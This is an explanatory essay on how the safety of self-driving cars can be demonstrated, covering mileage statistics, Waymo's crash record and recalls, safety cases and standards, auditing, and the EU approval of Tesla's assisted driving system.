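Suppose a fleet has deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. After *n* miles without a death, an examiner can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate left satisfies

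e^(−*rn*) = 0.05,

so *rn* = ln 20, or about 3. The upper bound on the death rate, with 95% confidence, is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that an autonomous fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that makers can't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

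The human death rate is about the same today. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles. For 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 in the first quarter, which would require 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 1.12 for the first six months, which would require 268 million.

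The driverless fleet has changed far more. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered 1.3 million miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) says the company adds about 50 million a quarter. In October the head of its parent company, Alphabet, said the total had passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Waymo drove most of those miles after it had started selling rides, so the total doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock.

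Waymo has now driven the required distance, but the calculation also requires that nobody died, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Each such crash raises the mileage needed. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that the bell-curve approximations many studies use are inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The table therefore uses the Poisson distribution, which suits rare events, and assumes that each crash kills one person.

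| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 5 | 956 million |
| 10 | 1.5 billion |

A fleet five times as safe as human drivers still has a 45% chance of failing the strict version of this test by having at least one death within 272 million miles.

The number of miles needed also depends on what is counted. Driverless Future argued that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and calculated 291 million miles. The national rate is only a rough benchmark because it includes motorcycles, country roads and freeways, while nearly all of Waymo's evidence comes from city streets.

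Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. At 50 million miles a quarter, that is 44 years of driving. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare its death rate with the human rate, and it doesn't report deaths as a separate category.

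### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag are common enough for a comparison between Waymo and human drivers. The table gives Waymo's figures for its 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash in which its car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. The intervals in the last column are calculated from Waymo's totals, assuming the human rate is exact.

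| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any airbag set off | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The first row has the widest interval because it rests on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers. The most recent one that Waymo cites, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the paper found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. The current figures are 93% and 96%, so the advantage has held while the mileage grew almost fivefold.

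The reduction is smaller for some types of crash. Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected of human drivers, a reduction of 48%. They were in 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To compare its robotaxis with human drivers on similar roads, Waymo takes human crash rates from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. That adjustment matters a lot because human rates range from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than the San Francisco benchmark, but would have only 66% fewer than the Phoenix one. Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash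 rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too lenient if Waymo does less night driving than other cars and too strict if it does more.

Waymo has to report even minor contact to NHTSA, whereas about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this under-reporting. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be large, at 74%, so the correction alone doesn't explain the result. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows, so they probably understate its advantage.

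Robotaxis also often drive with nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data to find that Waymo drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag reply is stronger because the reductions in airbag crashes and injury crashes are almost the same.

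The comparison is also Waymo's own, and Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reports that some safety advocates call its data incomplete. Waymo publishes the crash list and mileage so others can check its calculations, and the crashes come from its mandatory reports to NHTSA. One gap is that Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the police report, and marks it "unknown" in the meantime. Six more serious crashes would triple the count but still leave a reduction of about 84%. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, and 90% fewer when compared with recent car models only. This is a useful check because it uses insurance claims instead of police reports, though it isn't independent of Waymo.

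None of these objections comes close to explaining an 80% gap. But the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, while the standard in the UN rules is a competent and careful driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Its record therefore shows that the cars beat the average driver by a wide margin, but not how they compare with a competent and careful one.

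### Why a good average doesn't prove robustness

Suppose one mile in 10,000 has some unusual condition in which Waymo's cars have 100 times as many injury crashes per mile as they do elsewhere. That would raise their overall rate by only 1%. Waymo's 82% reduction would still round to 82%, so nobody looking at the total would notice a problem.

An examiner can instead apply the rule of three to each condition. About 27,000 of Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall in this condition. Even if the cars had no injury crashes in those miles, the upper bound would be about 111 injury crashes per million miles, or 29 times the human benchmark. The human rate is probably higher in that condition too, but nobody has measured it. The rule gives no upper bound for a condition the cars have never driven in. Snow is close to being such a condition, since Waymo says its cities get no appreciable amount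 of it.

The same figures give some evidence that the cars are robust to changes they have encountered often. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the rate for human drivers varies more than threefold across the five areas. Waymo's performance therefore stays fairly steady when the streets and local drivers change. But Waymo chose these cities and prepared for each, so the result may not hold in a city with very different conditions.

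Crash rates also leave out failures that don't end in a crash. If a car drives past a stopped school bus a hundred times and no child steps out, its crash record is the same as that of a car that waited each time. Most of the failures below involved no collision, so they would hardly have affected the comparison with human drivers.

### Failures on the road

#### Dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they cross. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars held up traffic while they waited for a reply. Waymo suspended the service and said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could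 cross more decisively. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, said it was looking into the incident.

All the cars relied on the same remote staff, and the power cut made many of them need help at once. On a normal day, a car that came to a single dark signal would have got an answer from the staff quickly, so years of such encounters would have looked like good evidence that the fleet could cope. The rule of three assumes that miles are independent, so it does not account for a failure that affects much of a fleet at the same time.

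#### Stopped school buses

In this case Waymo's own software changed. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of what went wrong. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

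On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case of one of its vehicles driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, then recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, opened its own inquiry in January 2026, as School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) reports.

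On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix was complete. This suggests that the cars still don't reliably wait for school buses. It doesn't prove that the fix failed to lower the rate of incidents, because the cars had driven with the fault for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year had passed since.

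#### Flooded roads

In April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed down and drove into floodwater, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept it away. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's recall report covers driving systems dating back to March 2022. If the weakness was there from the start, Waymo's cars had it for four years without it showing in their average crash rate.

Waymo's interim remedy of keeping its cars away from likely floods didn't prevent disruption on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but didn't pause the service until about 11 a.m. By then, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, one car was blocking traffic at a flooded junction in San Francisco and another had broken down elsewhere in the city. Keeping cars away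 from a condition therefore works only as well as the company can predict which streets it will affect.

#### Closed freeway lanes

In the construction-zone incidents that led to Waymo's June 2026 recall, the cars drove past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

The problem came back despite the new software Waymo sent out in June. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. On another freeway, a car had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt at the construction site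 and no vehicles collided. It then paused freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that the California halt was the company's second in the state that year.

Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, though The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites another report that gives 3,871. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

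Waymo's published crash comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. A regulator who relied on the reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would have had no evidence about freeways, the roads that led to the ban.

#### Glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA sought to determine whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond properly to it. The agency also asked about any updates that could affect the system's performance in those conditions, including when Tesla made them and how it had assessed their effect on safety.

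Low sun and fog are much more common than a citywide power cut, so Tesla's cars must have driven in them very often. But because Tesla's system is driver assistance, miles without a crash are evidence about the driver and the software together. A car whose cameras are blinded by glare every morning can still have no crashes if its driver is watching the road. To learn how robust the software is on its own, an examiner would need to know how often drivers took over in glare, and what the car would have done if they hadn't.

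### What a software update does to the evidence

The school bus fault is a real example of an update weakening old evidence. Even if Waymo's cars had driven faultlessly around school buses before the August 2025 release, those miles would have been a poor guide to the new version, because the fault appeared in a feature that the engineers had not changed.

Waymo's crash comparison combines the miles from all its releases. Waymo reasonably points out that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that smaller groups of miles would give less certain results. Researchers who study automatic emergency braking also combine data from several makers. Waymo adds that it judges each new release by a separate process before the cars use it, and uses the crash figures only to check that process afterwards. The combined average is therefore best read as useful evidence that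 Waymo usually produces safe releases, not as a test of the current one.

The opposite approach is to restart the mile count from zero with each release. Suppose a release stays on the road for eight weeks, roughly as long as the one with the school bus fault. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would drive about 31 million miles in that time. If no one dies, the upper bound on the death rate is 9.7 per 100 million miles, nearly nine times the human rate. No release would stay on the road long enough to show that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. A serious injury rate below the human benchmark is easier to show, because it would take only about 14 million miles without a serious injury, which the fleet drives in less than four weeks.

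Discarding all the old miles is too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. An authority could count part of them. If each release drives *m* miles, and each update reduces the value of all earlier miles to a share *w* of what it was, the evidence for the current release builds up to

*m* + *wm* + *w*²*m* + … = *m*/(1 − *w*).

If *m* is 31 million and *w* is one half, the evidence is worth 62 million miles. To reach the 272 million miles needed to demonstrate a death rate when no deaths have occurred, *w* would have to be about 0.89. Nobody has measured *w*, and a single number is too simple because an update can affect some conditions more than others. A change to the route planner may leave the evidence about braking for pedestrians almost intact but invalidate the evidence about construction zones. The maker would have to argue for each condition separately, by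 showing what changed and rerunning the tests that the change could affect.

Changes to the operational design domain (ODD) also make crash records harder to interpret. Since Waymo began keeping its cars away from likely flooding, the cars have encountered fewer floods, so the fleet's crash rate may fall without the cars getting any better at handling water. When Waymo lifts such a restriction, the miles driven under it will provide almost no evidence of how the cars behave on a flooded road. To interpret a falling crash rate, an authority needs the miles and crashes for each release, along with the restrictions in force at the time.

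## Turning test results into a case for approval

A maker applying for approval of an automated driving system (ADS) may have thousands of results from damaged images, simulators, test tracks and public roads. The authority wants to know whether the car is safe enough to sell, which no single result can show. A safety case is an argument, based on all the results, that it is. The maker starts with a claim about the whole car, such as that it poses no unreasonable risk, and splits it into smaller claims until a test, a calculation or a document can support each one.

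For example, one branch of such a case might claim that a robotaxi stays safe when rain soils its cameras. The car has cameras and lidar, and drives in a city at up to 50 km/h in rain of up to 20 mm/h (these figures are invented).

### From "lack of robustness" to claims someone can check

The branch follows the method that Schnitzer and colleagues tried out on a driverless regional train. They start from a list of known weaknesses of AI, such as inaccurate labels, unrealistic synthetic data and lack of robustness. For each weakness, a team of AI, safety and railway specialists sets goals that, if met, would show that the weakness is absent. The team turns each goal into a "verifiable requirement", which must be either met or not met. Developers then measure, fix what fails and measure again until every requirement is met.

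For the camera software that finds the track, "lack of robustness" became three goals. The developers had to argue that deliberate attacks don't matter for this train, show that the software copes with every difficult condition in its operational design domain (ODD), and search for weaknesses that nobody had listed. The requirement for the listed conditions, which include droplets on the lens, is

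*P*(*Dᵢ*) ≥ *vᵢ* for every condition *i*,

where *P*(*Dᵢ*) is the performance in condition *i* and *vᵢ* the minimum for that condition. This is a fixed floor, set separately for each condition according to how likely and how severe it is. The published example gives no values for *vᵢ*, and Schnitzer and colleagues hoped that further case studies would show how to choose them.

The robotaxi's maker can't copy the train's argument about attacks, because the train's risk analysis rated the chance of a tailored attack as negligible. A robotaxi drives past signs and walls that anyone can reach, so its case needs a separate branch for attacks. The rain branch also needs claims about noticing the problem and reacting to it, which the train example doesn't cover.

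| Claim | Yes-or-no requirement | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions are defined | Soiling in 500 hours of wet driving stays within the range tested | Whether those hours represent salted winter roads |
| The effect is known | The maker has tested the detector at every level of soiling | Whether spray on a test rig resembles spray from a lorry |
| The tolerance is justified | The detector sees far enough for the car to stop | How many late detections are acceptable |
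| The car notices soiling | A monitor catches all 300 test cases | Which cases to include |
| The fallback works | The car cleans the lens, slows down or stops safely | What counts as a safe place to stop |
| No hidden weakness remains | A search finds no soiling pattern that defeats the system | When to stop searching |

### Rain on the cameras

The maker first measures soiling as the share of the front camera's view that water or dirt obscures. In the 500 wet hours this share never exceeded 40%, so the tests go up to 40%. The maker sprays a real lens on a rig and records the same street scenes through clean and soiled lenses, so that only the soiling differs. Guo and Song found that dirt does more harm when it hides a road user, so some of the drops must cover pedestrians in the camera's view.

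If the maker adds the drops by computer instead, it has to show that they are realistic. Schnitzer and colleagues require two checks for synthetic data. The model must perform about as well on real images as on synthetic ones, and its internal activity must look similar for both. They added the second check because similar scores might depend on which images the developers happened to compare.

The table shows the distance within which the detector finds 99% of pedestrians, and the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance on a wet road with 5 metres to spare.

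| Share of view obscured | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection distance | 60 m | 50 m | 40 m | 27 m | 15 m |
| Highest safe speed | 71 km/h | 63 km/h | 54 km/h | 41 km/h | 24 km/h |

The speeds come from the requirement

detection distance ≥ *vr* + *v*²/(2*a*) + 5 metres,

with the values used earlier, a reaction time *r* of 0.8 seconds and wet braking *a* of 5 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h the car needs 35 metres. It can therefore drive at full speed while soiling obscures up to 20% of the view, but has to slow to 40 km/h above that, and above 30% it has to clean the lens or stop. This gives the floor a reason, which the 95% in the earlier detector example lacked. It doesn't settle what happens to the 1% of pedestrians whom the camera finds too late. The maker has to show that the lidar finds them, or that the late detections are brief and don't all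 concern people in dark raincoats.

None of this helps unless the car knows how dirty its lens is. A monitor estimates the soiling, and it caught all 300 cases of heavy soiling (above 30%) on the rig. By the rule of three, it misses at most about 1% of such cases. Heavy soiling occurred ten times in the 500 wet hours. If the car spends 5% of its time in the wet, that is once per 1,000 hours of driving. Suppose simulation and traffic data suggest that one unnoticed episode in 1,000 would kill someone. The risk is then at most

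0.001 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour,

which is a tenth of the EU's indicative figure for a whole vehicle. Whether a tenth is a fair share depends on the rest of the safety case, since fifty branches that each used a tenth would add up to five times the figure.

The calculation goes further than the train method, which doesn't estimate the probability of harm, but its result depends heavily on which cases were tested. Suppose the 300 cases all involved mud or large drops, but a tenth of heavy soiling on real roads is a thin greasy film that the monitor never detects. The monitor then misses about 10% of cases instead of 1%, and this branch alone uses up the EU's whole figure. An assessor should therefore spend more time on how the maker chose the 300 cases than on the arithmetic.

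The fallback needs testing in a closed-loop simulator and on a track, including some tests with an empty washer tank, because the car has to pull over while its front camera is nearly blind. A storm also dirties many cars at once, and a hundred robotaxis stopping in the same downpour could cause trouble even if each one stopped correctly, much as in the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than its staff could answer.

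Finally, the maker searches for patterns of drops that make the detector and the monitor fail together. Schnitzer and colleagues include this search because nobody can show that a list of conditions is complete. They also warn that splitting a claim into smaller ones can lose part of its meaning, so the original claim can be false even if all the smaller ones are true.

All six claims have to be true. If an assessor is 95% confident in each, their confidence in all six together could be as low as 70%. A safety case with hundreds of claims therefore needs either very strong evidence for each or several independent lines of defence, such as a lidar that would detect the pedestrian anyway.

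### What each standard contributes

Five technical standards cover different parts of this argument.

| Standard | Subject | A problem it covers in the rain branch |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | The washer pump fails |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without any fault | A working camera can't see through drops |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | The training data contain no greasy lenses |
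| ISO/TS 5083 | The whole ADS, at Levels 3 and 4 | Detector, monitor and fallback each work, but not together |
| UL 4600 | The whole safety case | The maker never considered road salt |

ISO 26262 is the oldest of them. It requires engineers to rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the harm could happen, and whether the driver could prevent it. A higher rating requires stricter development work. A driverless car has nobody on board to prevent the harm, which tends to raise the rating.

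ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a fault, such as rain on a working camera. It classifies situations by whether they are dangerous and whether the engineers know about them. The aim is to make dangerous situations, both known and unknown, rare enough. The rig tests address known situations, and the search for harmful drop patterns addresses unknown ones.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to machine learning, where safety depends heavily on data. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, testing and safety case of the complete driving system. UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. It contains long lists of topics that a safety case must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment.

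None of the five specifies how far a camera must see in the rain, so a maker that follows them all still has to justify the 35 metres itself.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor judges whether the evidence supports the claim. In their review of robustness auditing, Owotogbe and colleagues ask that the claim include its conditions and pass mark. In the rain branch, one such claim is that the detector finds 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres when 20% of the view is obscured. The auditor must also state the limits of the conclusion and when to review it.

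How much an auditor can find out depends on access, which the review divides into three kinds:

- With **black-box** access, the auditor can spray the lens and watch what the car does, but can't tell why it failed or how near it came to failing.
- With **white-box** access to the network's internal numbers, the auditor can search for the worst pattern of drops directly.
- **Outside-the-box** access covers code, data, documents and the maker's own test results. It could reveal that the maker ran 340 monitor tests and left out 40 failures.

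The last kind is probably the most valuable for the rain branch. An auditor who had only the car would need weeks of spraying to repeat 300 tests, and would never learn about the missing 40.

Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for auditing methods from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners whether they seemed relevant and practical. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of their ratings. Their comments led to one more requirement, on parts that outsiders control. In the rain branch, that might be a lens coating. If the supplier changes the coating, water forms different drops, and the rig test results no longer apply to the car on the road. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits, so they could be sensible and still make little difference.

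Auditors can also end up checking whether work was done instead of what it achieved. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's article on robustness into seven checks, including stress testing, attacks by a test team and a backup for failed components. Six of them concern whether the maker ran a test or built a mechanism, and only the check on confidence scores concerns a result. A robotaxi could pass those six and still hit people in the rain. The checks are useful as an outline for a safety case, though one of them, a way to hand control to a human, doesn't suit a car with no driver.

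### Keeping the case valid after approval

The rain branch depends on assumptions that can stop being true after the car goes on sale, so the maker has to keep checking them. Crashes are too rare to use for this. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 11 million hours a year would have about one death from unnoticed soiling every nine years, but it would record about 30 cases of heavy soiling on an average day. If the true rate were twice what the maker assumed, the maker would see it in the records within a few wet weeks, probably before anyone was hurt.

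The monitor can't count the cases it misses, so those need a separate check. Depot staff could photograph the lenses of a few cars after every wet shift, or a program could look for pedestrians that the lidar detected and the camera missed. UL 4600 calls such measurements safety performance indicators. A bad reading means some claim in the case is wrong, even if there has been no incident yet.

An update can invalidate the evidence for some claims but not others. If the maker retrains the detector, it has to measure the detection distances again, but the 500 hours of soiling data still hold. A new camera housing changes how the lens gets dirty, so the maker has to re-examine nearly every claim. If the maker wants to drive on motorways at 100 km/h, the required detection distance rises to 104 metres, which the detector can't meet even with a clean lens. The safety case helps the maker choose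 what to examine most closely, but the maker still has to rerun the other tests, as Waymo's school bus fault showed.

### Tesla's application in Europe

Tesla wants to sell its supervised driving system across the EU. The system is driver assistance, not an ADS, so the disputed claim is that the driver and the software together are safe. The dispute is still instructive because it is about what evidence exists and who may see it.

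The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026 under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation. This article allows exemptions for new technology that conflicts with existing rules, if the maker shows that the technology is at least as safe. Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of evidence, lists five exemptions Tesla requested. They would let the car start manoeuvres without asking the driver to hold the wheel (one exemption for motorways and another for other roads), start manoeuvres even when the driver seems inattentive, corner harder than the rules allow, and exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

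#### What Tesla published

Most of the crash data come from North America. The table gives major collisions per million miles in 2025. The manually driven cars in it are Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road | Tesla's system, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
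| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

The system had 45% fewer major collisions than American drivers on highways and 40% fewer on local roads. Compared with European drivers, it showed no difference on highways and had 4% fewer on local roads, which could be due to chance. The European comparison may be unfair to Tesla, since European roads may be safer for everyone, including its system. If so, neither comparison shows how much the system would help in Europe.

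Tesla also concedes that the fleet figures don't control for weather, road surface, time of day or congestion, so they are almost useless for supporting a claim about rain. Drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy, which would make it look safer than it is.

In Europe, Tesla's test drivers covered 993,940 miles with no collision that Tesla attributed to the system. Ordinary European Tesla drivers would have about 0.25 major collisions over that distance on the same mix of roads, so a system no better than they are would have a 78% chance of having none. By the rule of three, the system's true rate could be up to 12 times theirs. The tests on fixed routes in six cities are more informative about behaviour. Tesla reports a pass rate above 99% over 230,000 encounters with features such as crossings and traffic lights. At roundabouts the rate was 98.9%, or about 77 failures in 6,974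 tests. Tesla reports no safety-critical events. The tests ran from June to late November, so they included little winter weather.

Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined Tesla's studies for Reuters also found the European mileage too small to compare crash rates. Tesla had instead used measures such as hard braking, honking and indicator use. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, the researchers considered hard braking a fair but limited proxy, and honking and indicator use poor ones. They saw no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

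#### What RDW did, and what it keeps secret

RDW says it didn't rely on Tesla's data alone. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, some of it in extreme weather. RDW's experts also checked how Tesla had collected its data and reviewed the statistics. The document gives no pass marks and no results by condition, so readers can't tell how the car performed in extreme weather.

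It does contain one figure that outsiders can use. Nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since approval "without any relevant incidents". Over that distance, on the same mix of roads as in Tesla's European tests, ordinary Tesla drivers would have had about four major collisions. If the system's users had none, that is fairly good evidence that they do no worse. But RDW doesn't define "relevant", and a crash that it blamed on the driver might not count.

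RDW has refused to release its test documents, citing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. Tesla had pressed it for confidentiality since 2024, though RDW says it decides for itself what to withhold. Norway's road authority has seen some of the Dutch data and says that Tesla's public statistics make the cars look safer than those data do. This partly supports RDW, because it suggests that regulators had better evidence than the public did. But it also means that the public has been debating the cars' safety using the less reliable figures.

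#### What the European Transport Safety Council contests

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, disputes RDW's statement that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety, though it doesn't oppose the technology in principle. European cars must already have automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping aids, so ETSC wants evidence of a benefit beyond those. RDW has said that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, but that comparison doesn't show whether it adds such a benefit.

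One of the nine questions in ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) is very close to the rain branch. ETSC asked whether RDW knew of the American investigation into how Tesla's system detects glare and other poor visibility, and what Tesla had changed in the European version. This amounts to asking for the branch's evidence that the monitor works. RDW doesn't mention the subject in its later explanation.

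ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) adds that drivers pay less attention the more capable a system seems, and asks how RDW assessed this over months of ordinary use. It also points out that Europe has no independent body to investigate such systems on the road. ETSC (2026) reports that Denmark recognised the Dutch approval on 10 June, although the Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the car's behaviour.

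#### The vote

The EU's member states had not voted on Tesla's assisted driving system by 4 December 2026. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) gives 15 December as the date of the vote. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, which had objected to the system's speeding and its driver monitoring, now says it will vote in favour. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla has tightened the monitoring and lowered the maximum by which the car may exceed the posted speed limit from 50% to 10%. It has also renamed the system from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving.

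Sources differ on what happens after a failed vote. Claims Journal reports that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals, while RDW says that without a majority the exemption stays valid in the Netherlands and other states can decide for themselves. The two may be describing different outcomes, a formal refusal and a vote that falls short of a majority.

### Objections to approval by safety case

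**Makers choose their own claims.** The robotaxi's maker picked 99%, 5 metres and the 300 test cases, and a maker that wants approval will tend to pick numbers that help it get approved. A similar bias weakened the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the plane was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Makers whose robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles will be tempted to assume the same.

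An authority can limit the problem by setting some of the claims itself, such as the comparison the maker has to use, and by paying an independent team to look for flaws in the argument. Unlike a list of passed tests, the rain branch at least shows the maker's choices, so someone can object to the 5 metres.

**The evidence stays confidential.** Makers have a fair claim to keep their code and their networks' parameters secret, and it would be unwise to publish the exact pattern of drops that blinds a camera. But a competitor couldn't copy a detector from knowing that its range is 40 metres when a fifth of its view is obscured. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety who helped write European rules on automated driving, told Reuters that he saw no reason why details of RDW's testing and the system's performance couldn't be public. Authorities could publish the claims, the pass marks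 and the results by condition, and withhold the rest. That would include some of the tests, so that makers can't tune their systems to pass them.

**Authorities lack the expertise.** A neural network that drives a car is very different from a brake. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 approvals a year and spent more than 18 months on Tesla's. Other countries relied heavily on its work, so a mistake by RDW could spread across Europe. Emails obtained by Reuters also show Tesla trying, with some success, to set the methods of the evaluation. RDW says such contact is routine and its assessment was independent.

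The best reply is that France and Germany objected, and Tesla changed its driver monitoring and speed settings. This suggests that a second authority with the power to refuse can catch problems the first one accepted. It doesn't show that either authority had the skills to judge the network itself, since a regulator can recognise speeding and inattentive drivers without knowing anything about machine learning.

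In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that approval under the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles never resolves the uncertainty. The regulation limits where the cars may drive, tests their overall behaviour and relies on surveillance after sale. Eriksson concludes that this removes the separation between testing a car and selling it, and that the public become subjects in an experiment that never ends.

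This seems right as a description. No maker can show a low death rate before its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, and the rain branch has assumptions that only a fleet on the road can check. Regulators also approve medicines with some risks still unknown and monitor them afterwards. But unlike patients in a drug trial, a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi hasn't agreed to take part and can't withdraw. Waiting for certainty also does harm if the cars turn out to be safer than the drivers they replace.

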